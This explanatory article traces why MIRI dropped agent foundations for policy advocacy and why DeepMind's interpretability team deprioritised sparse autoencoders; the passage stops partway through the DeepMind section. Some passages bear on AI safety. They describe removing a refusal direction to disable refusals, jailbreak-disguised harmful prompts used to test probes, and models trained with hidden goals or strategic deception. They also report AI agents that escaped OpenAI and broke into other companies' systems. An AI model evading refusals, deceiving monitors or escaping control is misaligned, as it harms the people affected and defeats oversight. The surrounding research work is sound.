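# Giving up slow-maturing AI alignment research for near-term work

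## What is slow-maturing alignment research, and what replaces it?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that people can trust to help with their goals, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Researchers disagree about how much basic understanding a solution needs. Some study today's models and hope for results within months. Others have pursued long-payoff agendas, research programmes whose results they expect to be useful only after many years. Since about 2020, several organisations have moved staff and money from these programmes to near-term work, meaning research, policy or advocacy that should have an effect within months or a few years. The dispute centres on two long-payoff agendas, agent foundations and ambitious interpretability. Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents and goals are, and ambitious interpretability is the attempt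 to understand completely how a neural network computes what it does.

Much of the dispute is about whether slow-maturing research will produce results soon enough. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, usually human-level or beyond. A programme's payoff lag is the time between starting it and being able to use its results. If a programme starting today has a lag of fifteen years and human-level AI arrives in ten, the finished results will come too late to help with it.

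Money can shorten some lags but not others. Serial research time is the calendar time a line of work needs because each step depends on the one before. If a theory requires four successive results, and each takes five years, four teams will need the same twenty years as one, because each result has to wait for the one before it. By contrast, a hundred people can test a hundred chatbot behaviours in the same week. Mathematical and conceptual research tends to be serial, since nobody can state the next question properly until someone has settled the previous one.

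### Agent foundations

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agent foundations is the search for principles that would hold for any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its design. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the open problems, begins with standard decision theory's assumption about how the agent relates to its environment.

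In the standard picture, an agent has a function that assigns an outcome to every available action, and it takes the action with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a man playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pictures, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. A robot in the real world is part of the world it tries to predict. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and the model should also include the robot's own next choice.

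A choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent cares only about money and knows itself so well that it is certain it will take the ten. To compare its options, it must work out what it would get by taking the five. The usual method is conditional probability:

P(outcome | take the five) = P(outcome and take the five) / P(take the five)

Both terms on the right are zero, and 0/0 has no value. The agent cannot evaluate the option that it knows it will reject.

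An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that chooses between five and ten dollars by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no such proof.

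Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent did not take the ten. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent acts on it by taking the five, a mistake that further thought does not correct.

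The example shows that a definition of good choice can look complete and still fail when the agent making the choice is part of the world it reasons about. It is not a prediction about today's chatbots, which do not choose by searching for proofs.

A related difficulty is how an agent can trust a modified version of itself. An agent that learns or rewrites its own program needs some assurance that its more capable later self will pursue the same goals. It cannot get this by predicting everything the later self will do, because a self it could fully predict would be no more capable. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways to go wrong. If the agent trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, its beliefs become inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. If it trusts the successor for no reason, it can postpone a task forever, always confident of doing it later.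 The results they reported in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome instead of the best one. They treat AI alignment as another form of the same problem, with a human in place of the earlier self and an AI system in place of the successor.

These questions depend on one another, which is a reason to expect a long wait before the research becomes useful. A theory of trust needs an account of what would happen if the successor acted in different ways, and that account must also cover the agent's own later decisions. It would be hard for separate teams to work on each half and combine their results at the end.

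### Ambitious interpretability

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but not the rules the network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then have to reverse engineer what those numbers compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. The difficulties begin at the first step, with choosing the parts.

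Neurons are the small units whose activity a network passes from layer to layer. In large language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't simply work through the network neuron by neuron, as they could if one neuron responded only to dogs and another only to the colour red. A leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog".

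In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

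Simple geometry explains why this works. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1. A reading along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and a reading along either of the far ones gives about −0.81. The network can remove these four false signals by setting negative values to zero and subtracting a small amount from everything else, which slightly weakens the true signal. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons. However the five directions are rotated, each neuron's activity changes with at least four of the five features, so neither neuron has a single meaning.

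Researchers are uncertain how much of this carries over to full-sized networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons with mixed meanings do not prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the simple case of a network with room for every feature to have its own perpendicular direction. Those directions may still lie at an angle to the neurons, so that each neuron picks up several features. In either case, a researcher has to find the meaningful directions before explaining anything. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's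 activity into many parts, few of which are active at once.

Researchers can identify parts of a model but are still far from explaining the whole. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the programme. In 2022, the explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained specially to be readable. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that Gao can propose. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the potential benefits justify the attempt.

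### The near-term alternatives

The closest substitute is pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial knowledge of a model's internals to solve specific safety problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) ties this work to proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. Other near-term work need not involve looking inside the model. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, while monitoring means checking for signs of trouble during use, for instance in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Technical governance develops ways to enforce rules on AI, such as methods for checking what a data centre is computing. Public advocacy tries to persuade officials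 and voters that such rules are necessary.

Most of this work is more legible than a long-payoff agenda, meaning that an outsider such as a funder can more easily judge whether it is worthwhile. But it provides weaker assurance. Barez and colleagues note that a behavioural test can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. In their comparison of research styles, pragmatic interpretability has a shorter expected time to impact and works better on large models. They rate ambitious interpretability as more robust to deception, meaning that a model hiding its aims would have more trouble defeating it. That rating describes what a finished method might offer, since most of its results so far come from small models under controlled conditions.

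### What "abandoning" can mean

Critics and defenders of the shift both talk about organisations abandoning slow research, and the word covers several different events.

An organisation can close a team, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, did with its agent foundations group. The researchers may continue their work elsewhere. If they scatter, much of their tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement they have not written down, goes out of use.

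An organisation can instead lower a programme's priority because it thinks an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere. Google DeepMind did this with sparse autoencoders. The team said the technique had some use, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. It takes a similar view of complete reverse engineering, which it regards as one bet among several and wants some researchers to keep pursuing.

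The claim that a programme has failed is stronger, because it is about the research rather than the budget. It requires showing that the question has no answer or that the methods cannot find one. People can believe this without wanting to cut anything. One reader who replied to Gao's essay argued that fully understanding AI systems is unattainable because they contain too much detail for any human. The same reader liked most of the research done under the ambitious heading and wanted it to continue, partly because it seemed more likely than other work to apply to future AI systems. So a closed team or a smaller budget is, by itself, weak evidence that the ideas were bad.

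### Payoff lag is a forecast

Nobody can measure how long research takes to become useful until it does, so calling it "slow" beforehand is a prediction, and informed people disagree about it. The DeepMind team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years. Another reader of Gao's essay, who favours ambitious interpretability, proposed calling a research agenda promising if it could produce results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour on top. Both use a ten-year horizon but expect different things from it. This may be partly because they differ in how much they expect from a handoff, in which AI systems continue an unfinished research programme.

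A slow programme can also produce useful results long before it reaches its goal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that strengthening or weakening a language model's internal activity along a single direction changes how often the model refuses requests. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may represent refusal in other ways too, so the finding falls well short of a full explanation. It still provides a way to control refusals, but attackers can also use it to prevent many of them by removing the direction.

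Agent foundations has also had by-products. One is an analysis of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Demski and Garrabrant set out four mechanisms behind it, which Garrabrant had earlier worked out with David Manheim. They range from statistical noise, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone and finds the team worse than expected, to deliberate manipulation by an intelligent adversary. These distinctions didn't require a finished theory of agency, and they apply directly to near-term work, where a proxy task is such a measure. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that would score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception because it catches only explicit admissions.

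## Why did MIRI drop agent foundations for policy advocacy?

MIRI dropped agent foundations because its leaders lost hope that the research would produce significant results in time. They came to think that persuading governments to halt AI development had a better chance, though still a small one. MIRI had made agent foundations its main work in 2013, and it parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. For part of the time between, it put most of its effort into a different research programme. Its leaders judged that programme a failure in 2020, but MIRI never reported finding that agent foundations did not work.

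### Agent foundations and the engineering push

MIRI had changed course before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In a history published in January 2024, MIRI says it spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it made agent foundations its primary focus, while also trying to get the young alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start.

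The engineering push began four years later, in 2017. MIRI called it a big transitional year and took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. Nate Soares, then its executive director, described the aim in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He and his colleagues wanted to find new foundations for AI that people could align, and to make those foundations practical enough to use. They also wanted to avoid gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, because it produces systems that interpretability researchers struggle to read. A different method might produce systems whose reasoning people could follow from the start.

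Unlike agent foundations, the 2017 push was an attempt to find a new way of building AI. MIRI kept most of it private. An employee explained in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the organisation had made its research closed by default because it feared speeding up progress toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Because of this secrecy, outsiders still cannot examine what the researchers tried.

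### What "largely failed" referred to

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the project but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Only a flaw in the theory would count against the ideas themselves, and Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for it. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the work, others moved to new experiments, and some left MIRI.

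Part of the reason was speed. Soares argued that the field was working under a deadline, so researchers on a project that was too slow would do better to switch to one with a real chance of shaping the first human-level systems. This test compares how long research will take to produce results with how long remains before those systems arrive, so even a sound idea can fail it. MIRI's leaders applied it to their own favourite project three years before they applied it to agent foundations.

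In the same document, MIRI described agent foundations as separate research that had been running in parallel, and wrote about it with some enthusiasm. It named two pieces as its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Cartesian frames, a framework by Scott Garrabrant. Standard models of an agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with a stable channel for inputs and outputs. Garrabrant instead treated the boundary as depending on how one divides up a physical situation. This goes back to the starting point of *Embedded Agency*, that a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

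The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner begins with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence toward those that predict well. Its usual guarantees assume the truth is on the list. An agent smaller than its world cannot list every way the world might be, so it needs rules for reasoning when the truth may not be on its list. Kosoy thought the framework would let researchers apply learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it. Demski also reported new work that year, including a decision-theory argument he considered a fairly large result.

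This evidence shows that the verdict of 2020 was not about agent foundations, though it doesn't show that agent foundations was on course to solve alignment. The MIRI employee who explained the secrecy later made the same distinction, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought that the research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. (The comment dates the push to 2020 and 2021, but the description fits the project that MIRI dates to 2017–2020.) This is one insider's opinion, and it isn't based on any measure that a donor could check.

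### Two years without a plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better. It supported both agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Total spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when MIRI had its largest staff, to $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI's senior people used the time to argue with other alignment researchers and to write down why they were so pessimistic. They thought humanity understood far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems. In their view, most of the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what the problem required, and much of the research elsewhere avoided the hardest parts. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022,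 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke but opened with the claim that humanity would not solve the alignment problem or even try very hard.

MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in technical work before they had an alternative to it. Until 2023, they thought a technical solution was more likely than an international agreement to stop AI development, because the difficulties of such an agreement seemed so obvious.

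### What changed in 2023

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since the previous autumn, announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and, to that end, explain the danger to a broad public. It would also keep a research portfolio, but policy and communications would probably come first.

MIRI gave three developments as reasons for the change, in addition to its declining hope in alignment research. One was that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. These staff already thought human-level AI might be close, and the new models made it more plausible to some of them that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the point and noted that ChatGPT had reportedly gained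 100 million users within two months of launching.

The public also took the argument better than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week and led to a question at a White House press briefing. Prominent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also began to warn of extinction, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability that AI would lead to catastrophe.

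"Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI was therefore choosing between two small chances, and a modest change in either could reverse their order. Events in 2023 gave MIRI good evidence that people would listen but much weaker evidence that governments would act, since a senator who asks for a probability may still be unwilling to support a treaty.

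### How short were MIRI's timelines?

The announcement includes a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers. Their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the board, was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6. One researcher predicted 52 years, which raises the mean considerably. If ten people had answered, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 10.4 years.

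Nine years is a short time for basic research, but these forecasts alone do not make agent foundations hopeless. Their median was about 2032, and the DeepMind interpretability team thinks it reasonable to expect useful results within ten years. MIRI's stronger argument is how difficult it thinks the problem is. In the discussion under the announcement, a staff member replying to critics referred to the view that a solution was very likely generations away. If the research needs fifty years, it will come far too late whether AGI takes nine years or fifteen. The same person conceded that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

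Other readers disputed that premise. One thought that researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. This reader counted only ten to twenty people who had ever developed original approaches, many of them sharing the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about what others could do. The reader compared them to physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped the assumption. On this view, a field can look stuck, even to its own members, shortly before a breakthrough.

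The comparison shows that sudden progress is possible, but not that it is likely, because people remember the physicists who succeeded and forget the programmes that stayed stuck. The head count is better evidence. If fewer than two dozen people have tried, their failure is a small sample from which to infer that the problem needs generations. Another critic, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought it had been overconfident then about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard alignment was. Nobody has settled how hard alignment is, and much of the case for dropping the research depends on the answer.

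### The research manager's dissent

Bourgon printed an objection from inside MIRI in a footnote, crediting it only to "Lisa". This was Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa named in the acknowledgements. She was a senior hire who managed MIRI's research programme, according to Harlan Stewart in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation. But she thought it was better placed to contribute through research in the medium to long term, and that it should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers. She wanted that research to shift toward technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a company met them. MIRI could also use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for this purpose. She believed scientific advisers, regulators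 and decision-makers at AI companies would respond better to technical arguments than the public would to philosophical ones.

MIRI adopted part of this proposal. In spring 2024 it launched a technical governance team, initially Thiergart and Peter Barnett, to study the technical side of regulation. It did not use the agent foundations researchers as she had suggested.

In her footnote, she also wrote that she expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years. Almost three years have passed, and no government has adopted the halt that MIRI wants, which fits her forecast about regulation. It doesn't show that her plan would have done better, since MIRI did not try it at the scale she had in mind.

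### The end of the agent foundations team

In January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research staff. Within six months, MIRI had decided to drop the agent foundations team. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said that taking part in the process that led to the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by applying for grants and looking for work.

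MIRI used gentler language in its June newsletter, writing that Garrabrant and the others would be "parting ways" with the organisation at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI capabilities advanced, they had grown steadily more pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes", and had moved on to other priorities. MIRI thanked the team for "some stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of the most important problems humanity faces.

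Senior leaders had considered keeping the researchers, either by redirecting the team to a different subject or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity handles the money and paperwork for a project that runs itself. Donors would have given restricted funds that MIRI could spend only on that group, much as it did for AI Impacts, another research organisation. The newsletter gives no reason why leaders rejected these options.

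MIRI probably did not drop agent foundations for lack of money. In December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, after spending less than planned (MIRI, 2024). Keeping a small group of theorists for another year would not have threatened the organisation, although it would have taken money and attention that leaders wanted for the new work.

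There was also a reasonable case for separation. A research group inside a campaigning organisation shares its political reputation, and some funders who value the mathematics may dislike the campaign. A separate group can approach those funders, set its own agenda, and stop depending on managers who doubt that its work will matter. At least one outsider who had drafted an open letter against the decision came to agree after talking with the team. But separation helps only if the researchers can continue their work elsewhere, and in August 2024 Demski had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured funding.

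### What is a pause for?

Readers of the June newsletter asked why MIRI had stopped supporting agent foundations, a kind of research that needs decades, when the organisation wants decades of extra time. MIRI wants to stop AI development until people know how to continue safely, and a halt is valuable because it gives researchers time to work on alignment. Agent foundations looks like an obvious candidate for that work, since it is theoretical, slow and independent of the design of any particular model.

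One reader proposed judging any strategy by multiplying the delay it achieves by the rate at which researchers gain insight into alignment. Suppose AGI is nine years away, as in MIRI's poll, and a treaty doubles that to eighteen. If the shift to advocacy has also halved the rate of progress, the field learns only as much as it would have without either (18 × ½ = 9 × 1). If nobody does any research, a halt of any length adds no understanding.

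A member of MIRI's staff answered that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee personally thought it was better for the programme to exist. The answer is coherent, because someone can believe that a pause needs research without having to fund every programme that might be pursued during one. But anyone who gives this answer can no longer argue that the research would take too long, since a long halt would remove the deadline. Someone who still would not fund agent foundations for use during a halt must doubt the research itself or think that someone else should pay for it.

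Soares and Yudkowsky have a more radical reason. According to MIRI, both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. It should first make people more intelligent, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to them. In the reader's formula, they think the rate of progress for today's humans is close to zero, so a halt should be used to raise that rate. Soares also argued that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume building AI, whereas human enhancement carries much lower risks and has clearer criteria for success. The announcement presents this pessimism as the two men's own view, and not everyone at MIRI shares it.

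The plan needs a very long halt. Nobody can yet scan a brain in nearly the detail that uploading would require. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader estimated that raising intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades to generations. Another replied that scientists already know enough genetic variants to add about 30 IQ points in an embryo, and probably much less in an adult. Even if that optimistic figure is right, an embryo edited tomorrow would take about twenty-five years to become a researcher. A third reader suggested trying longer training instead. Universities routinely spend several years training a specialist, but the alignment field had never tried a programme of that length before deciding that people were not clever enough.

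Enhanced researchers would also presumably benefit from their predecessors' work, so even someone who accepts the whole plan has a reason to keep some theory going. That reason is weaker the longer the halt lasts. If governments stop AI for fifty years, losing a few years of agent foundations research makes little difference, because people can restart it once the halt is in place. But if governments manage only a fragile three-year pause, the field may spend most of it recruiting and training researchers. Stewart described MIRI's goal as stopping frontier AI development "for a very long time", and dropping agent foundations makes most sense if MIRI achieves that.

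### What has advocacy produced?

In May 2024, MIRI said that its communications strategy aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would be enough. One can measure its work against that goal or against smaller steps toward it, such as publications, audiences, conversations with officials and changes in what officials do.

MIRI has produced a great deal. Its governance team submitted comments on AI risk management to NIST, the US standards agency, and commented on a framework that four senators had proposed. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. According to MIRI (2025), millions of people have seen the pair's interviews or appearances. The governance team followed the book with a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

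The pace increased in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. It also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, which MIRI hopes will reach people who do not already worry about extinction. By June MIRI had published an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six new papers ready for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. In September the Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* carried a guide to compute verification and advice for people who want to enter the field.

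Contact with legislators is harder to assess. In its December 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive, and that various members of Congress had told its staff the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI did not name them, and politicians have good reason to be polite to an author. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). This is better evidence because it was a public act, and it shows that one legislator knew of the book and thought it worth showing to his colleagues.

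There is little evidence so far that MIRI's advocacy has changed policy. MIRI itself wrote that it "remains to be seen" how far the members' interest would turn into action. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who is highly sympathetic to MIRI's concerns, hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. He told the audience that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat", and MIRI quoted him in its own update. Neither that update nor MIRI's December 2025 appeal lists a law, vote or treaty negotiation that resulted from its work.

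Even if policy had changed, it would be hard to show that MIRI caused it. Concern about AI grew during 2026, but so did the reasons for it. Yudkowsky and his co-authors list several, including Anthropic's discovery that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, and the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI and broke into other companies' systems in July. MIRI has pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. MIRI may have contributed to some of this. But a bestselling book and a summer of alarming incidents would both likely worry people, and nobody has separated their effects.

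Near-term work can also be hard for outsiders to judge. They can easily count papers and interviews, but these are means to an end. Under the 2025 appeal, prospective donors asked MIRI which of its past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. The employee who answered called the book another "slam dunk" and said that MIRI deliberately avoids restricting itself to projects with short, clear chains from spending to result. MIRI could have defended its work on agent foundations on the same grounds.

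The absence of a treaty is weak evidence against the strategy. MIRI worked on agent foundations for eleven years before letting the team go, and it has been campaigning for about three. Governments usually take more than three years to negotiate arms-control agreements, even when they already want them. An international halt may also take a long time to produce results, and it faces the same deadline that MIRI applied to its research.

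### The money

Before 2024, donors gave to MIRI mainly for alignment research, and MIRI did not know how many of them would fund a campaign. It also saw that the campaign might be easier to fund, because the basic case was simpler and less technical. The change therefore made MIRI's work easier for donors to understand, although nothing in MIRI's accounts of the change suggests that this was the reason for it.

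The first real test was MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. It raised $3.4 million, well short of the $6 million target but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. About $1.8 million came from individual donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, matched $1.6 million of that. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that some 350 people gave. More than half were new donors, but the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals.

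Two large gifts then removed the shortfall. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together with the fundraiser, the gifts brought in about $16.3 million, about three-fifths of it from Moskovitz, and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI can therefore fund its new strategy for at least a few years, but it depends more on one donor's judgement than on a wide base of support. The gifts show that some donors believe in the campaign, but they aren't evidence that it changes policy.

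### Has MIRI gone back to alignment research?

MIRI never completely stopped doing alignment research. In December 2024, a member of its communications team told the forum user Roko that its research portfolio still included some alignment work, "though much less than before". A year later, MIRI described this as "a small amount" of in-house technical research. Its median budget for 2026 allotted $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, but the research figure includes most of its governance work, so spending on alignment must be considerably lower.

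The donations of early 2026 gave MIRI the means to restart a larger programme, but there is no sign that it has done so. None of the most recent posts on its website in December 2026 reports alignment research. They include a memo on AI agents that could operate outside human control, a collection of Chinese government statements on AI governance and an offer of free copies of the book. One former employee took up alignment full time in January 2026, but has since left and works independently.

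MIRI now says on its website that its past efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that its priority is to inform the world. It wants AI development to stop, but still only until someone has solved the alignment problem.

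## Why did DeepMind's interpretability team stop trying to explain whole networks?

The team stopped because complete explanations still looked far out of reach, while partial knowledge of models was already proving useful. Sparse autoencoders, its main tool for explaining whole networks, had also performed worse than simpler methods on a practical problem. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, and in December 2025 it published a general case for judging interpretability by its results on measurable tasks. How soon AGI might arrive mattered less here than at MIRI, because Google DeepMind would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away.

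### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each time a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that list mixes together many more features than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. Its encoder converts the list into a much longer one, whose entries, called latents, are almost all zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's value by a fixed direction for that latent and adds up the results. The sum should reproduce the original numbers.

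Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. In a common version, training searches for the latents and directions that minimise

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active latents)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose its weight, λ. A higher λ gives a shorter description that misses more of the model's activity. Suppose that activity contains "mentions a dog" at strength 3 and "is in French" at strength 1, along perpendicular directions. If λ is 2, using both latents gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 0 + 4 = 4. Using only the dog latent leaves an error of 1 and gives a loss of 1 + 2 = 3, so training favours leaving out the French latent. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 1 with both latents and 1.5 with only the dog latent, so training favours keeping both.

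The description is incomplete, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the whole network. Google DeepMind reports that the error, the part the description misses, is significant and shows no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders pick up new concepts that were previously part of the error, so it is more than random noise.

The latents can also be misleading. Weak activations often make no sense to a human reader. A latent for a general concept may fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers, so an "animal" latent might not activate on dogs. Because the penalty limits only the average number of active latents, a few can activate on a large share of all text without having a clear meaning. The DeepMind researchers largely removed these by penalising latents that activate often more heavily, which made the reconstruction slightly worse.

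The team spent much of 2024 on research of this kind and measured its progress by how much reconstruction error remained at a given level of sparsity. It later called this a significant tactical error. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how reducing the error without eliminating it affected the tool's usefulness.

### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported a more direct test in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually support ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones.

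The standard tool for this is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The team compared this with probes limited to one or a few of an autoencoder's latents. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers, so it has many chances to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts to learn fewer accidental patterns and cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

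They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The harmful requests came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not in the training data.

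The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about twenty latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

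The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This lowered performance by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So the autoencoder was discarding information that the task required.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why, but suspected a mixture of three causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. Their autoencoders may have missed some of the right concepts, which better training might fix. The autoencoders may also have had latents for the accidental patterns, so that a probe could learn those just as easily.

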